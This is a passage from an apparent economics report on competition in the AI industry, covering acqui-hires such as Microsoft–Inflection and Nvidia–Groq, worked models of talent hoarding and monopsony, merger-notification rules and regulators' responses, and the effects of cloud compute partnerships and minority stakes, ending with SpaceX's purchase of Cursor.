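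The buyer would most likely stop training the start-up's models and use the start-up's researchers and methods to develop its own. Few such deals would be killer acquisitions in the strict sense, because much of the knowledge would survive. They would still remove a possible competitor, as Facebook's purchase of Instagram may have done. A deal made only for the staff is closer to an acqui-hire.

The grocery and trademark studies suggest, however, that two leading labs would eventually offer fewer separate models if they merged. The drug mergers suggest that they would also do less research than they did apart, though the Seagate case shows that this isn't inevitable.

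### How to tell whether a project was dropped

Researchers studying the drug industry can use a commercial database that tracks each project's progress regardless of who owns it. Without an equivalent for AI, an investigator would have to combine several kinds of records.

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dates when a website, app or model closed | The start-up's product is no longer on sale | The buyer may have built the technology into its own product |
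| Computing time used by each project | Training of the start-up's model stopped | The project may already have been failing |
| Code changes and staff assignments | Researchers and methods moved to other work | A reassigned team may contribute little |
| Plans and emails from before the deal | The buyer saw the start-up as a threat | A few messages may not reflect the company's reasons |
| The price, compared with the start-up's value on its own | The buyer expected a large gain | The gain could come from savings or from weaker competition |

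Public records alone are weak evidence. In *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days*, SOMO reports that the websites of 67% of 191 acquired companies had closed or now led to the buyer's site, but warns that this doesn't prove the buyers shut the companies down. Companies' internal records are more informative, but many are created only after the purchase. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, Snyder (2026) thinks this lack of early evidence is the main reason US agencies challenged none of the 41 deals that five technology giants began between January 2024 and June 2026. Eight of those deals were AI-related purchases by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

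Even with good records, researchers would need a comparison group, because many AI projects fail without any merger. Following the drug study's approach, they could compare start-ups bought by frontier labs with start-ups bought by companies that had no competing model. If projects in the second group continued more often, and the two groups had been equally active before the purchase, the difference would be hard to explain as ordinary failure.

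## What do acqui-hires do to competition?

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, note that Facebook bought the file-sharing service Drop.io in 2010, closed it and gave its chief executive a new job. Mark Zuckerberg said that year that Facebook bought companies "to get excellent people". In the AI version of the acqui-hire, the buyer hires the people without buying the company, which continues to exist.

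An acqui-hire can weaken competition for customers if the start-up would have become a serious rival. It can also weaken competition for researchers, because the start-up no longer bids to keep them.

### How the deals work

In an article for ProMarket, Kazimirov calls this kind of deal a quasi-merger. The buyer hires the founders and most of the research team and pays for a non-exclusive licence, so the start-up can still license its technology to others. Kazimirov thinks buyers care little about the technology itself. They pay the fee mainly so that the start-up can repay its investors, and part of it keeps the remaining company going.

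Suppose investors have put $400 million into a start-up, and a large company pays $600 million for a licence. The start-up pays $500 million to its shareholders and keeps $100 million. The investors have made a profit and the start-up still owns its models, but the researchers who would have built the next one have left for new jobs.

### The main cases

In February 2026, three Democratic senators wrote to the FTC and the Department of Justice about these deals (U.S. Senate, 2026). The table draws on their letter and on Kazimirov's account of what happened to the start-ups.

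| Deal | Date | Price | What moved | What became of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Most of the staff; a licence | Left model development for user interfaces |
| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | – | Co-founders and other staff; a licence | Left model development for AI agents |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | – | Co-founders and other staff; a licence | Left model development for user interfaces |
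| Meta–Scale AI | June 2025 | More than $14 billion | Chief executive and other top staff; a 49% stake | Lost major customers and cut 200 jobs |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and the research team; a licence | Cognition AI bought it the same month |
| Nvidia–Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Chief executive, president and other staff; a licence | Formally still independent |

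The senators gave no price for the Adept and Character.AI deals. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the Groq deal at $17 billion.

Scale AI is an unusual case because Meta bought a large stake in it while it was supplying training data to Meta's competitors. Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others left because they now saw Scale as part of Meta. Those labs lost a supplier they had chosen, although Scale's competitors presumably gained their business.

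Of the six deals, Nvidia's deal with Groq looks most like the purchase of a direct competitor. Groq designs chips for inference, and Nvidia already dominates the market for chips used in training. The deal matters to AI developers because they all need chips to serve their customers.

Acqui-hires continued in 2026, when Google made a similar deal with Hume AI, a voice AI start-up. Large buyers also still make ordinary takeovers. SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes an AI coding tool, outright in an all-share deal. The deal valued Anysphere at $60 billion, according to Bucco (2026), in *Cade libera compra da Anysphere pela SpaceX*, a report on its clearance in Brazil.

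### Three developers that stopped building models

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were all developing large language models before their deals. All three companies survived, but they stopped developing their own models and worked only on applications.

How much competition the deals removed depends on what the three start-ups would have done without them. Kazimirov leaves open whether the buyers pushed them out or they needed a new business anyway. Training a frontier model has become extremely expensive. If the start-ups had already failed to raise enough money for their next models, the deals did customers little harm. Their cash balances and any rejected funding requests from before the deals would be good evidence of whether they had failed to raise enough.

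The buyers put the engineers they had hired in charge of internal AI units and released their own models within months. This could have increased competition in some cases. Microsoft and Amazon had relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a stronger team gave each a better chance of becoming a competitor. Google, by contrast, already had leading models of its own.

Kazimirov ranks the deals in a similar order based on circumstantial evidence, such as how close the companies' products were, whether the buyer paid a premium and whether products disappeared. He considers Google's deal the most likely to have harmed competition and Amazon's the least likely, with Microsoft's in between.

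### Do the people stay?

An acqui-hire is a poor way to get talent if the people soon leave. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) used US Census data to compare workers who joined a company through the purchase of a start-up with regular hires, and found that the acquired workers were significantly more likely to leave. The data cover 1990 to 2011 and include 230,000 acquired workers, 1.6 million regular hires and 3,700 acquisitions, according to Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*.

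Accounts of Kim's earlier drafts disagree about how much more likely acquired workers are to leave than regular hires, and about when the difference appears. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, reports that 33% of acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, summarize Kim as finding most of the difference after the first couple of years. They also describe a study of LinkedIn profiles by Ng and Stuart, in which acquired employees stayed 1.75 years on average and comparable direct hires stayed 3.1 years.

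These figures may overstate how many people would leave after an AI acqui-hire. Kim's working paper focused on non-founding employees, who got a new employer without choosing one. In the AI deals, each researcher accepts a job offer, much as a regular hire does. Kim also found a smaller gap when the founders stayed with their team, as they did in most of the AI cases. However, the gap was also smaller when the start-up remained a separate unit, which is hardly possible when the buyer takes only the people.

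Employees who leave after an acquisition can compete with the buyer. After the drug company Eli Lilly bought the biotech company Hybritech, several businesses with roots in Hybritech, including Amylin and IDEC, became direct competitors to Lilly. High turnover reduces what the buyer gains from an acqui-hire, but can limit the lasting harm to competition.

### Removing the other employer

A large company that wants a start-up's researchers could offer them jobs without paying the start-up's investors. Bar-Isaac and his co-authors suggest that it may buy the start-up instead because the purchase removes the employer most likely to bid against it for those researchers. This gives the buyer *monopsony power*, an employer's ability to pay less because workers have few other places to go.

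In their model, an employee produces output worth *v*ₛ at the start-up and *v*ₐ at the large company. She also gets enjoyment worth *b* from working at the start-up, perhaps because she believes in its mission. The lowest wage either employer can pay her is *w*. Suppose *v*ₛ is $10 million, *v*ₐ is $11 million, *b* is $3 million and *w* is $2 million.

| | The large company tries to hire her directly | The large company buys the start-up first |
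|---|---|---|
| Where she works | Start-up | Large company |
| Her wage | $8 million | $2 million |
| Her enjoyment of the start-up | $3 million | None |
| Start-up owners' gain | $2 million | $8 million |
| Large company's gain | None | $1 million |
| Total | $13 million | $11 million |

If the two companies bid for her, the large one will offer up to $11 million. The start-up can keep her for $8 million, because she values staying there at $3 million. In an acqui-hire, the large company first pays the owners $8 million, which is what they would have earned by employing her at the minimum wage. It then has no competitor and can pay her as little as $2 million.

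The buyer's gain from an acqui-hire is *v*ₐ − *v*ₛ. Its gain from hiring directly is at most *v*ₐ − *v*ₛ − *b*, because it has to compensate her for what she gives up. It therefore always prefers the acqui-hire, and the deal is wasteful whenever

*v*ₛ < *v*ₐ < *v*ₛ + *b*

The start-up's owners do well in this example because the buyer goes away if they refuse to sell. If they know the buyer would instead try to poach the employee, they can expect to earn only $2 million by refusing. A buyer with all the bargaining power could then get the start-up for $2 million instead of $8 million. So the threat of poaching makes an acqui-hire cheaper, even when the employee would be better off where she is.

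The model assumes that very few employers can make full use of a worker's skills. That may be true of specialists in a narrow area, such as the design of a particular kind of chip, but it poorly describes well-known AI researchers, for whom several rich companies compete. Bar-Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that other potential buyers would weaken the motive for an acqui-hire. Researchers in the AI deals also negotiate their own contracts, so their employers are unlikely to push them down to a minimum wage.

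### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

Benkert and his co-authors study a different motive, *talent hoarding*, which means hiring people partly so that a competitor can't. In their model, the start-up operates in an unrelated market, so the buyer isn't trying to eliminate a future competitor.

Suppose two competing labs each earn $100 million, and a start-up is worth $10 million on its own. The start-up's team would be very useful to a lab whose work matches the team's skills, but much less useful to another.

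| Who hires the team | That lab's profit, before paying for the deal | The other lab's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – (both earn $100 million) | – |
| A well-matched lab | $125 million | $80 million |
| A poorly matched lab | $105 million | $95 million |

The first lab to discover the start-up is a poor match. If it buys the start-up for $10 million, it ends up with $95 million, which is $5 million less than it earns now. But if it does nothing, the second lab may turn out to be a good match and buy the start-up, cutting the first lab's profit to $80 million. If the probability of that is λ, the first lab's expected profit from waiting, in millions of dollars, is

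100 − 20λ

Buying is more profitable whenever λ is above 25%. At 50%, for example, waiting is worth $90 million. Once bought, the team adds $5 million to the first lab's profit, when it could have earned $10 million by staying independent or added $25 million at the second lab.

Benkert and colleagues assume that the buyer passes some of its efficiency gain on to consumers, but that consumers lose the start-up's product. If consumers gain from well-matched deals and lose from poorly matched ones, a ban on acqui-hires can help or hurt them. When λ is below 25% in the example, poorly matched labs don't buy, so a ban would stop only useful deals. At 30%, 70% of the buyers are poorly matched, and a ban could do a lot of good. At 90%, only 10% of them are. An authority that can't tell good matches from bad ones would have trouble knowing which of these situations it faces.

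Hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors, especially when a dominant company faces a challenger. This roughly describes Nvidia's position and perhaps frontier AI. But the motive is much weaker when buyers bid at the same time or the start-up can bargain hard, as a well-known AI company usually can. Benkert and colleagues had smaller targets in mind. They cite an FTC study of purchases that five technology giants made from 2010 to 2019 and did not have to report. About 65% of those purchases cost less than $25 million. They conclude that acqui-hires may deserve regulators' attention, though perhaps less than conventional mergers do.

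Their model also helps explain why the non-exclusive licence doesn't solve the problem. A company that buys technology it can't use well has a reason to license it to a competitor that can, but it can't license employees, because it doesn't own them. After an AI acqui-hire, other labs may still be able to license the start-up's existing models, but not its team.

Both papers are theoretical. To find out whether a lab had hoarded talent, an investigator could check whether the new employees got important work and enough computing power, and whether the lab's emails from before the deal mention other companies that wanted to hire them.

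### The case for acqui-hires

Researchers should be free to work where they like, and many can do more at a company with more chips. Kazimirov is critical of these deals but thinks courts cannot and should not stop employees from changing jobs. A rule against acqui-hires could easily trap people at failing companies.

The deals also let founders and investors get some money out of a company that can't raise enough to train its next model. Without the licence fee, the researchers might leave anyway and the investors would receive nothing. As with ordinary buyouts, the prospect of a payment may encourage people to start companies.

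But this form of exit has drawbacks compared with a full sale. Kazimirov writes that it lowers investors' hopes of very large returns and leaves some employees behind at a company with an uncertain future. Scale AI laid off 200 employees within weeks and ended its work with 500 contractors. Windsurf's remaining staff fared better because Cognition soon bought their company.

The argument that an acqui-hire rescues a failing start-up is therefore strongest when the start-up was running out of money and had no other serious offer. It is weaker for Groq, for which Nvidia was willing to pay at least $17 billion. A high price makes rescue less likely to be the main explanation, though it doesn't prove that the company could have survived alone.

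### Which deals companies must report

Critics say companies usually structure deals this way to avoid merger review. US companies have to notify the government before acquiring shares, assets or a stake in an unincorporated business worth more than certain amounts. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers generally falls outside these categories. Nvidia could therefore spend $20 billion on Groq without filing, even though a company that buys a factory for $150 million usually has to file.

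Evidence from smaller deals suggests that notification rules affect which mergers companies attempt. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Thomas Wollmann (2019) studied a change in US law that raised the notification threshold to $50 million in early 2001. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. Deals that still had to be reported showed no similar change. Wollmann attributes essentially all of the increase to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny.

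This is good evidence that notification deters some mergers between competitors, but AI acqui-hires differ from the deals in the study. Those mergers were small enough to escape notice, while newspapers covered Nvidia's deal with Groq. When companies don't notify the agencies of an acqui-hire, the agencies mainly lose access to the companies' documents and the chance to act before the staff have moved.

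A deal that companies don't have to report can still be illegal. The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, covers the acquisition of "any part of the assets" of another company, and courts have not settled whether a licence and a group of new employees count. A federal regulation also requires officials to ignore any arrangement made to avoid notification and to judge the deal by its substance. They would probably need evidence that the companies chose the structure for that purpose.

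### What US officials have done

The agencies began looking at these deals in 2024, when the FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft's deal with Inflection and made informal inquiries about Amazon's with Adept. By May 2025 the Department of Justice was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI.

In January 2026 FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said of acqui-hires that the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work". Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) reports that he saw no single rule for deciding when an acqui-hire becomes a reportable acquisition. He raised the possibility of new guidance but doubted that formal rules were the best solution. According to Goodwin, he also blamed the popularity of acqui-hires partly on the previous administration's hostility to ordinary acquisitions.

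In a letter the following month, the senators called the Meta, Google and Nvidia deals "de facto mergers" and urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. In March, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) asked Nvidia for the terms of the Groq deal. They cited a description of the deal as giving Nvidia "all of Groq's assets", which would be hard to reconcile with a mere licence.

Goodwin found no US enforcement action against an acqui-hire by mid-2026. In September, Reuters relayed a New York Times report that the Department of Justice was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department had opened the investigation soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of a system that rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

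According to the same report, the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. A fine might discourage other companies from using the same structure, but it would not make Groq an independent competitor again, because officials can't order its engineers to return.

### One deal before three authorities

Authorities outside the United States have gone further with Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and their decisions show how much depends on each country's law.

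The British competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. MSPowerUser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) quotes the authority's finding that the transfer of staff and other arrangements meant that "two enterprises are no longer distinct". The authority then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a major competitor to Microsoft's chatbots.

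The European Commission never examined the effects of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff. Foo reports in *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft’s hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* that seven EU countries had asked it to. They withdrew their requests after the EU's top court ruled that the Commission could not examine mergers below its revenue threshold in this way. The Commission is now encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires to it, according to Torys.

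In Brazil, the companies' local revenue was also too low for mandatory notification. But the competition authority, CADE, has an exceptional power to review smaller deals, and in May 2026 it ordered the companies to notify this one within 30 days. It reasoned that an AI start-up's main assets are often its intellectual property and skilled staff, so a deal that transfers both is economically similar to an ordinary acquisition. CADE had cleared the deal without conditions by mid-July, as Baumert (2026) reports in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*.

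CADE found reasons to review Google's deal with Character.AI too, but closed the case, partly because so much time had passed. It also opened investigations of Google's deals with Windsurf and Hume AI.

Both authorities that examined the effects of the Inflection deal concluded that it was unlikely to harm competition. Their conclusions are evidence against treating every acqui-hire as a disguised attempt to weaken a rival, and they suggest that authorities could review these deals under merger law without blocking many of them. But the conclusions were forecasts, and Inflection's small share of the chatbot market in 2024 is weak evidence of what its researchers might have built with another few years of funding. Nobody has yet published a retrospective on that question.

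## What do compute partnerships and minority stakes do to competition?

An AI developer keeps building models after a compute partnership, whereas a start-up has often stopped after an acqui-hire. But the developer now buys much of its computing power from a company that may own part of it, lend it money and train competing models.

Economists have studied the two parts of such a deal separately, in research on vertical mergers and in a smaller body of work on companies that buy small stakes in competitors.

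### What the contracts contain

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC technology staff's report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the terms, though many passages are redacted.

The cloud companies received shares or rights to profits, and several deals also gave them a cut of the developer's revenue. The developers also promised to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, which FTC staff call *circular spending*. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which then buys $4 billion of computing that costs the cloud company $2.5 billion to supply. The cloud company has in effect paid $2.5 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. One cloud company saw little risk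 in building data centres for its partner, because it could use or resell the capacity if the partner ran out of money.

Some terms limited whom the developer could deal with, such as Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI. At least one partnership required *parity*, which meant that the developer couldn't release new models through its own service before they were on the partner's cloud, or offer its direct customers substantially better ones.

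The cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. Another respondent called employees who worked inside the partner company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model was competitive.

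| Term | How it could help competition | How it could harm competition |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | Pays for training that the lab couldn't afford alone | Gives the supplier less reason to compete with the lab |
| Spending commitment | Gives the supplier a guaranteed buyer, so it builds more data centres | Leaves less of the lab's business for other suppliers |
| Exclusivity, parity or first refusal | Protects a supplier that builds custom hardware | Keeps other clouds out, or stops the lab from undercutting its partner |
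| Revenue share | Lets a lab with little cash pay later | Makes each sale less profitable for the lab |
| Access to information | Helps the two companies design better chips | Lets the supplier copy the lab's methods |

The staff found some evidence of both benefits and harms. Some of the computing discounts were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones, and one participant estimated that joint work on chips had improved the chips' performance for the price. But one cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Moving to another cloud can also be slow. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

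Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in an agency press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of important inputs. Her staff were more cautious, describing what the contracts allowed. They did not test whether competition had suffered, and did not find that anyone had broken the law. Their documents also end in September 2024, before most of the current investment was committed.

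### Bigger deals, less exclusivity

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the market for contracted computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts at their full value, including optional amounts, and leaves out the computing power that companies such as Google build for their own models.

The table combines its figures with the minimum payments that Sean took from Anthropic's securities filing. The investment figures come from Vaithyanathan, Fortune (2026), The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* and *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The figures for SpaceX's sales come from IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026).

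| Supplier | Investments in the two labs | Computing contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI; up to $5 billion pledged to Anthropic | $250 billion from OpenAI; at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic |
| Amazon | $50 billion in OpenAI; up to $25 billion in new money for Anthropic | $248 billion from the two labs together |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic |
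| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion pledged to Anthropic | – (mainly sells chips) |
| SpaceX | – | $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic |

When the FTC began its study, each lab had its own backers. Amazon and Microsoft have since invested, or promised to invest, in both labs. Exclusivity has weakened too. Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms, although Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner.

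Some of the investments may be a way for chip suppliers to compete. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and Anthropic has agreed to use large numbers of both. Nvidia has an obvious reason to invest, since it would rather Anthropic used Nvidia chips. FTC staff found a similar motive at one cloud company, which wanted to ensure that a major developer wasn't training only on a competitor's chips. A lab should get cheaper computing when suppliers compete for its business.

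But Anthropic also has a contract with Amazon that runs until April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach, and can drop parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver. Otherwise Anthropic must still make the minimum payments, so a new cloud company can compete only for whatever Anthropic needs beyond what those payments cover.

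The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. Rijo reports that Anthropic can't draw the money as cash, and that the 9% annual interest is added to the debt. The arrangement lets Anthropic use chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but Anthropic can't spend the loan with another supplier.

Anthropic's filing is much more detailed than the FTC's report, but Anthropic blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding. Filings by Anthropic's partners supply little of the missing information. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which both sides named in their 2026 filings.

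Even the size of Amazon's stake is unclear. In June, Fortune estimated it at a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the 12% cap in the contracts. The estimate may include notes that Amazon has not yet converted into shares.

### The double markup

The standard argument for vertical mergers is that they remove a *double markup*. When a supplier and its customer are separate companies, each adds its own margin, and the final price can be higher than a single merged monopolist would charge.

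Suppose a cloud company spends $2 on the computing for one task. A lab buys the computing, has no other costs, and sells the finished task. At a price of *p* dollars, customers buy 100 − 10*p* tasks.

| | Separate companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's price to the lab | $6 | – |
| Price to customers | $8 | $6 |
| Tasks sold | 20 | 40 |
| Combined profit | $120 | $160 |

The separate lab treats the $6 it pays for computing as its cost and adds $2. It ignores the $4 the cloud company loses whenever a customer leaves. A merged company takes that loss into account, so it charges less and earns more.

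The two companies could get the same result with a contract. The cloud company could charge a large fixed fee and then sell computing at its cost of $2, and the lab would set its price at $6. Anthropic's minimum payments work roughly this way, because using more of the capacity adds nothing to its bill until it reaches the minimum. Removing a double markup is therefore a weak argument for letting a cloud company buy a lab outright, since much of the benefit doesn't require a merger.

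A revenue share pushes prices the other way. If the supplier takes a fraction *r* of the lab's sales, the lab sets its price as if its marginal cost *c* had risen to

*c* ÷ (1 − *r*)

With a 20% revenue share, a cost of $2 becomes an effective cost of $2.50 for the lab, and its best price rises from $6 to $6.25. A partnership's revenue share can therefore bring back part of the markup that its spending commitment removes.

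### When it pays to cut off a rival

The main argument against vertical deals is *foreclosure*, in which a company cuts a competitor off from an input or gives it worse terms. A cloud company that owns part of one lab might refuse to supply another, charge it more or make it wait longer for new chips.

Foreclosure costs the supplier money because it loses a customer. Suppose a cloud company earns $15 on the computing behind every $100 that people spend with lab B. The company also owns part of lab A, which uses the same cloud and earns $30 on every $100 of sales. If the cloud company cuts B off, B can't find another supplier, and 40% of B's customers move to A.

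For every $100 that B loses, the cloud company gives up $15 of profit on computing but gets $6 back because A now needs more, a net loss of $9. Lab A earns an extra $12. If the cloud company owns all of A, it comes out $3 ahead. If it owns 14%, its share of A's gain is only $1.68, and it ends up $7.32 worse off. In general, foreclosure pays if

*s* × *d* × *v* > (1 − *d*) × *u*

where *s* is the supplier's stake in lab A, *d* is the share of B's customers who move to A, *v* is A's profit on their business and *u* is the supplier's profit on the computing. In the example, the stake would have to be above 75%.

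A small stake in one lab gives a compute supplier little reason to cut off a competing lab. The motive is stronger when the supplier trains its own models, as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX do, because it keeps all the profit from those models. A stake can also protect the lab the supplier has invested in. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would bear part of any loss it caused Anthropic.

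SpaceX is the clearest case of a company that supplies its competitors. It develops the Grok models, yet it rents computing power to Anthropic and to Google, for $920 million a month. Either side can end the Anthropic deal with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX apparently earns more from renting out its chips than it expects to gain by withholding them, which makes sense if few of Anthropic's customers would switch to Grok. If Grok became a closer substitute for Anthropic's models, SpaceX would have more reason to end the deal, though Anthropic's other suppliers would limit the damage.

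Cloud companies also control a route to customers. Their online marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. This growth suggests the partnerships have helped Anthropic sell its models. It also means a cloud company could hurt Anthropic by promoting its own models more heavily, even if it kept supplying chips.

### What happened after vertical mergers

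The closest parallel to these marketplaces comes from soft drinks. In 2010 PepsiCo and Coca-Cola each bought their largest US bottlers, which in many places also bottled brands owned by a competitor, Dr Pepper. *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Luco and Marshall, 2020) studied the effects by comparing these areas with others where bottlers stayed independent.

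Prices of Coca-Cola's and PepsiCo's own brands fell by about 1% where the companies had bought their bottlers, as expected when a double markup disappears. But prices of Dr Pepper brands sold by the same bottlers rose by slightly more than 1%. Once a bottler earned more on a bottle of Pepsi, it had a reason to steer shoppers away from Dr Pepper. A cloud company that sells its own models alongside a partner's has the same incentive to steer customers away from the partner's models.

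When the FTC approved the two purchases, it was worried instead about Dr Pepper's confidential business information, and it required PepsiCo and Coca-Cola to restrict their employees' access to it. The cloud companies' access to their partners' revenue figures and technical methods raises a similar concern.

*The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence on foreclosure from regional sports channels on cable television. Many of these channels belonged to cable companies that competed with satellite services for subscribers. US rules generally required the owners to offer their channels to competitors, but exempted channels delivered over land. In Philadelphia and San Diego, cable companies used the exemption to keep local sports off satellite.

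The study estimated what viewers would pay for each channel and how companies bargained over the channels, then simulated the markets with and without common ownership. On average, viewers gained from common ownership because the double markup shrank and more cable systems carried the channels. The results varied considerably between channels, and common ownership did more harm where the owner could shut out its competitors.

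Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade concluded in an influential 2007 survey that vertical mergers usually make companies more efficient and seldom hurt consumers. Marissa Beck and Fiona Scott Morton reviewed the research again in *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (2021) and found mixed results and no good basis for presuming that such mergers are beneficial. Their reading fits the soft-drink and television studies, in which the same merger helped some customers and hurt others.

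All these studies cover companies under common ownership. In a partnership, the cloud company and the lab keep most of their profits separate, so both effects should usually be weaker. If a contract has already removed the double markup, a full merger may mainly add a risk of foreclosure.

### Owning part of a competitor

A minority stake can weaken competition even if the investor has no influence over the company. Google competes with Anthropic for customers but receives part of Anthropic's profit, so it loses less when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini.

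The effect is small for a stake of Google's size. In the earlier example of two similar labs, one lab took a fifth of its extra sales from the other, and a full merger added $1 to the cost of each extra sale. If Google were the first lab and owned 14% of the second, the added cost would be only 14 cents. Anthropic's incentives wouldn't change, because it owns no part of Google.

The supply contract could matter more than the shares. If Google also earned $1 on the computing behind each of Anthropic's sales, each extra sale Google made would cost it another 20 cents on average, for a total of 34 cents. But while Anthropic uses less computing than the minimum it must pay for, it owes Google the same amount however many customers it has, so Google doesn't lose the 20 cents. A guaranteed payment therefore gives Google more reason to compete for Anthropic's customers than a payment based on use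 would.

Amrita Nain and Yan Wang found in *The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* (2018) that prices and profit margins in US manufacturing industries rose after companies bought minority stakes in competitors. This suggests that minority stakes can affect prices, so a stake shouldn't be ignored just because it gives no control. The finding is weaker evidence that the stakes caused the increases, since companies may prefer to buy stakes in industries where they already expect profits to rise.

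The AI stakes also differ from buying shares from another investor, because much of the money goes to the lab itself. When Google pays Anthropic for new shares, it gives a competitor money to train better models. That could easily help competition more than the 14-cent reduction in Google's incentive to compete hurts it, particularly if the lab couldn't have raised the money elsewhere. This argument is weaker for Anthropic today than it was in 2023, because Anthropic now has many willing investors.

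Amazon and Microsoft raise a further concern because they have interests in both leading labs. An investor that owns similar shares of both gains little when one wins a customer from the other. If its shares carry no votes, it has few ways to discourage the labs from competing, but consultation rights and regular access to financial information could give it more. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and that the cloud companies had used these rights to varying degrees.

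### SpaceX and Cursor

A supplier and its customer can also move from a partnership to a full merger. In April 2026 SpaceX said it had the right either to buy Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding tool, or to pay $10 billion to "work together" with the company. It chose to buy, and completed the purchase by mid-August, according to *SpaceX Has Officially Acquired AI Coding Startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (Deccan Chronicle, June 2026) suggests that SpaceX wanted Cursor partly because many expert programmers use it.

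SpaceX's choice between buying Cursor and paying for joint work makes this an unusually good case for asking whether a benefit is merger-specific. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX's AI division. Because the companies built the model before the purchase closed, this suggests that SpaceX didn't need to own Cursor to work with it, though both already knew the takeover was coming and may have cooperated more closely as a result.

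Cursor also sold access to other developers' models. On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. In the meantime, it would not give Cursor any new models.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it acted because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it also had a greater responsibility to control how customers used its forthcoming Astra model.

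Here an outside supplier cut off the merged company, whereas the usual concern about foreclosure is that the merged company will cut off its rivals. Developers who liked using OpenAI's models in Cursor still lost that option. If other suppliers reacted in the same way, a vertical merger could leave customers with fewer options even though the merged company hadn't refused to deal with anyone.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. A company that trains its own models can learn a great deal from a competitor's outputs, and one of the cloud companies in the FTC study planned to do so. But OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, so the decision made a competing product less attractive.

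The case proves little about vertical mergers because OpenAI and Musk were already fighting. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI to pull its models from Cursor*, notes that OpenAI's decision came months after an acrimonious lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI might have kept supplying Cursor if almost anyone else had bought it, or it might have stopped supplying any tool that a competing lab bought. One decision isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

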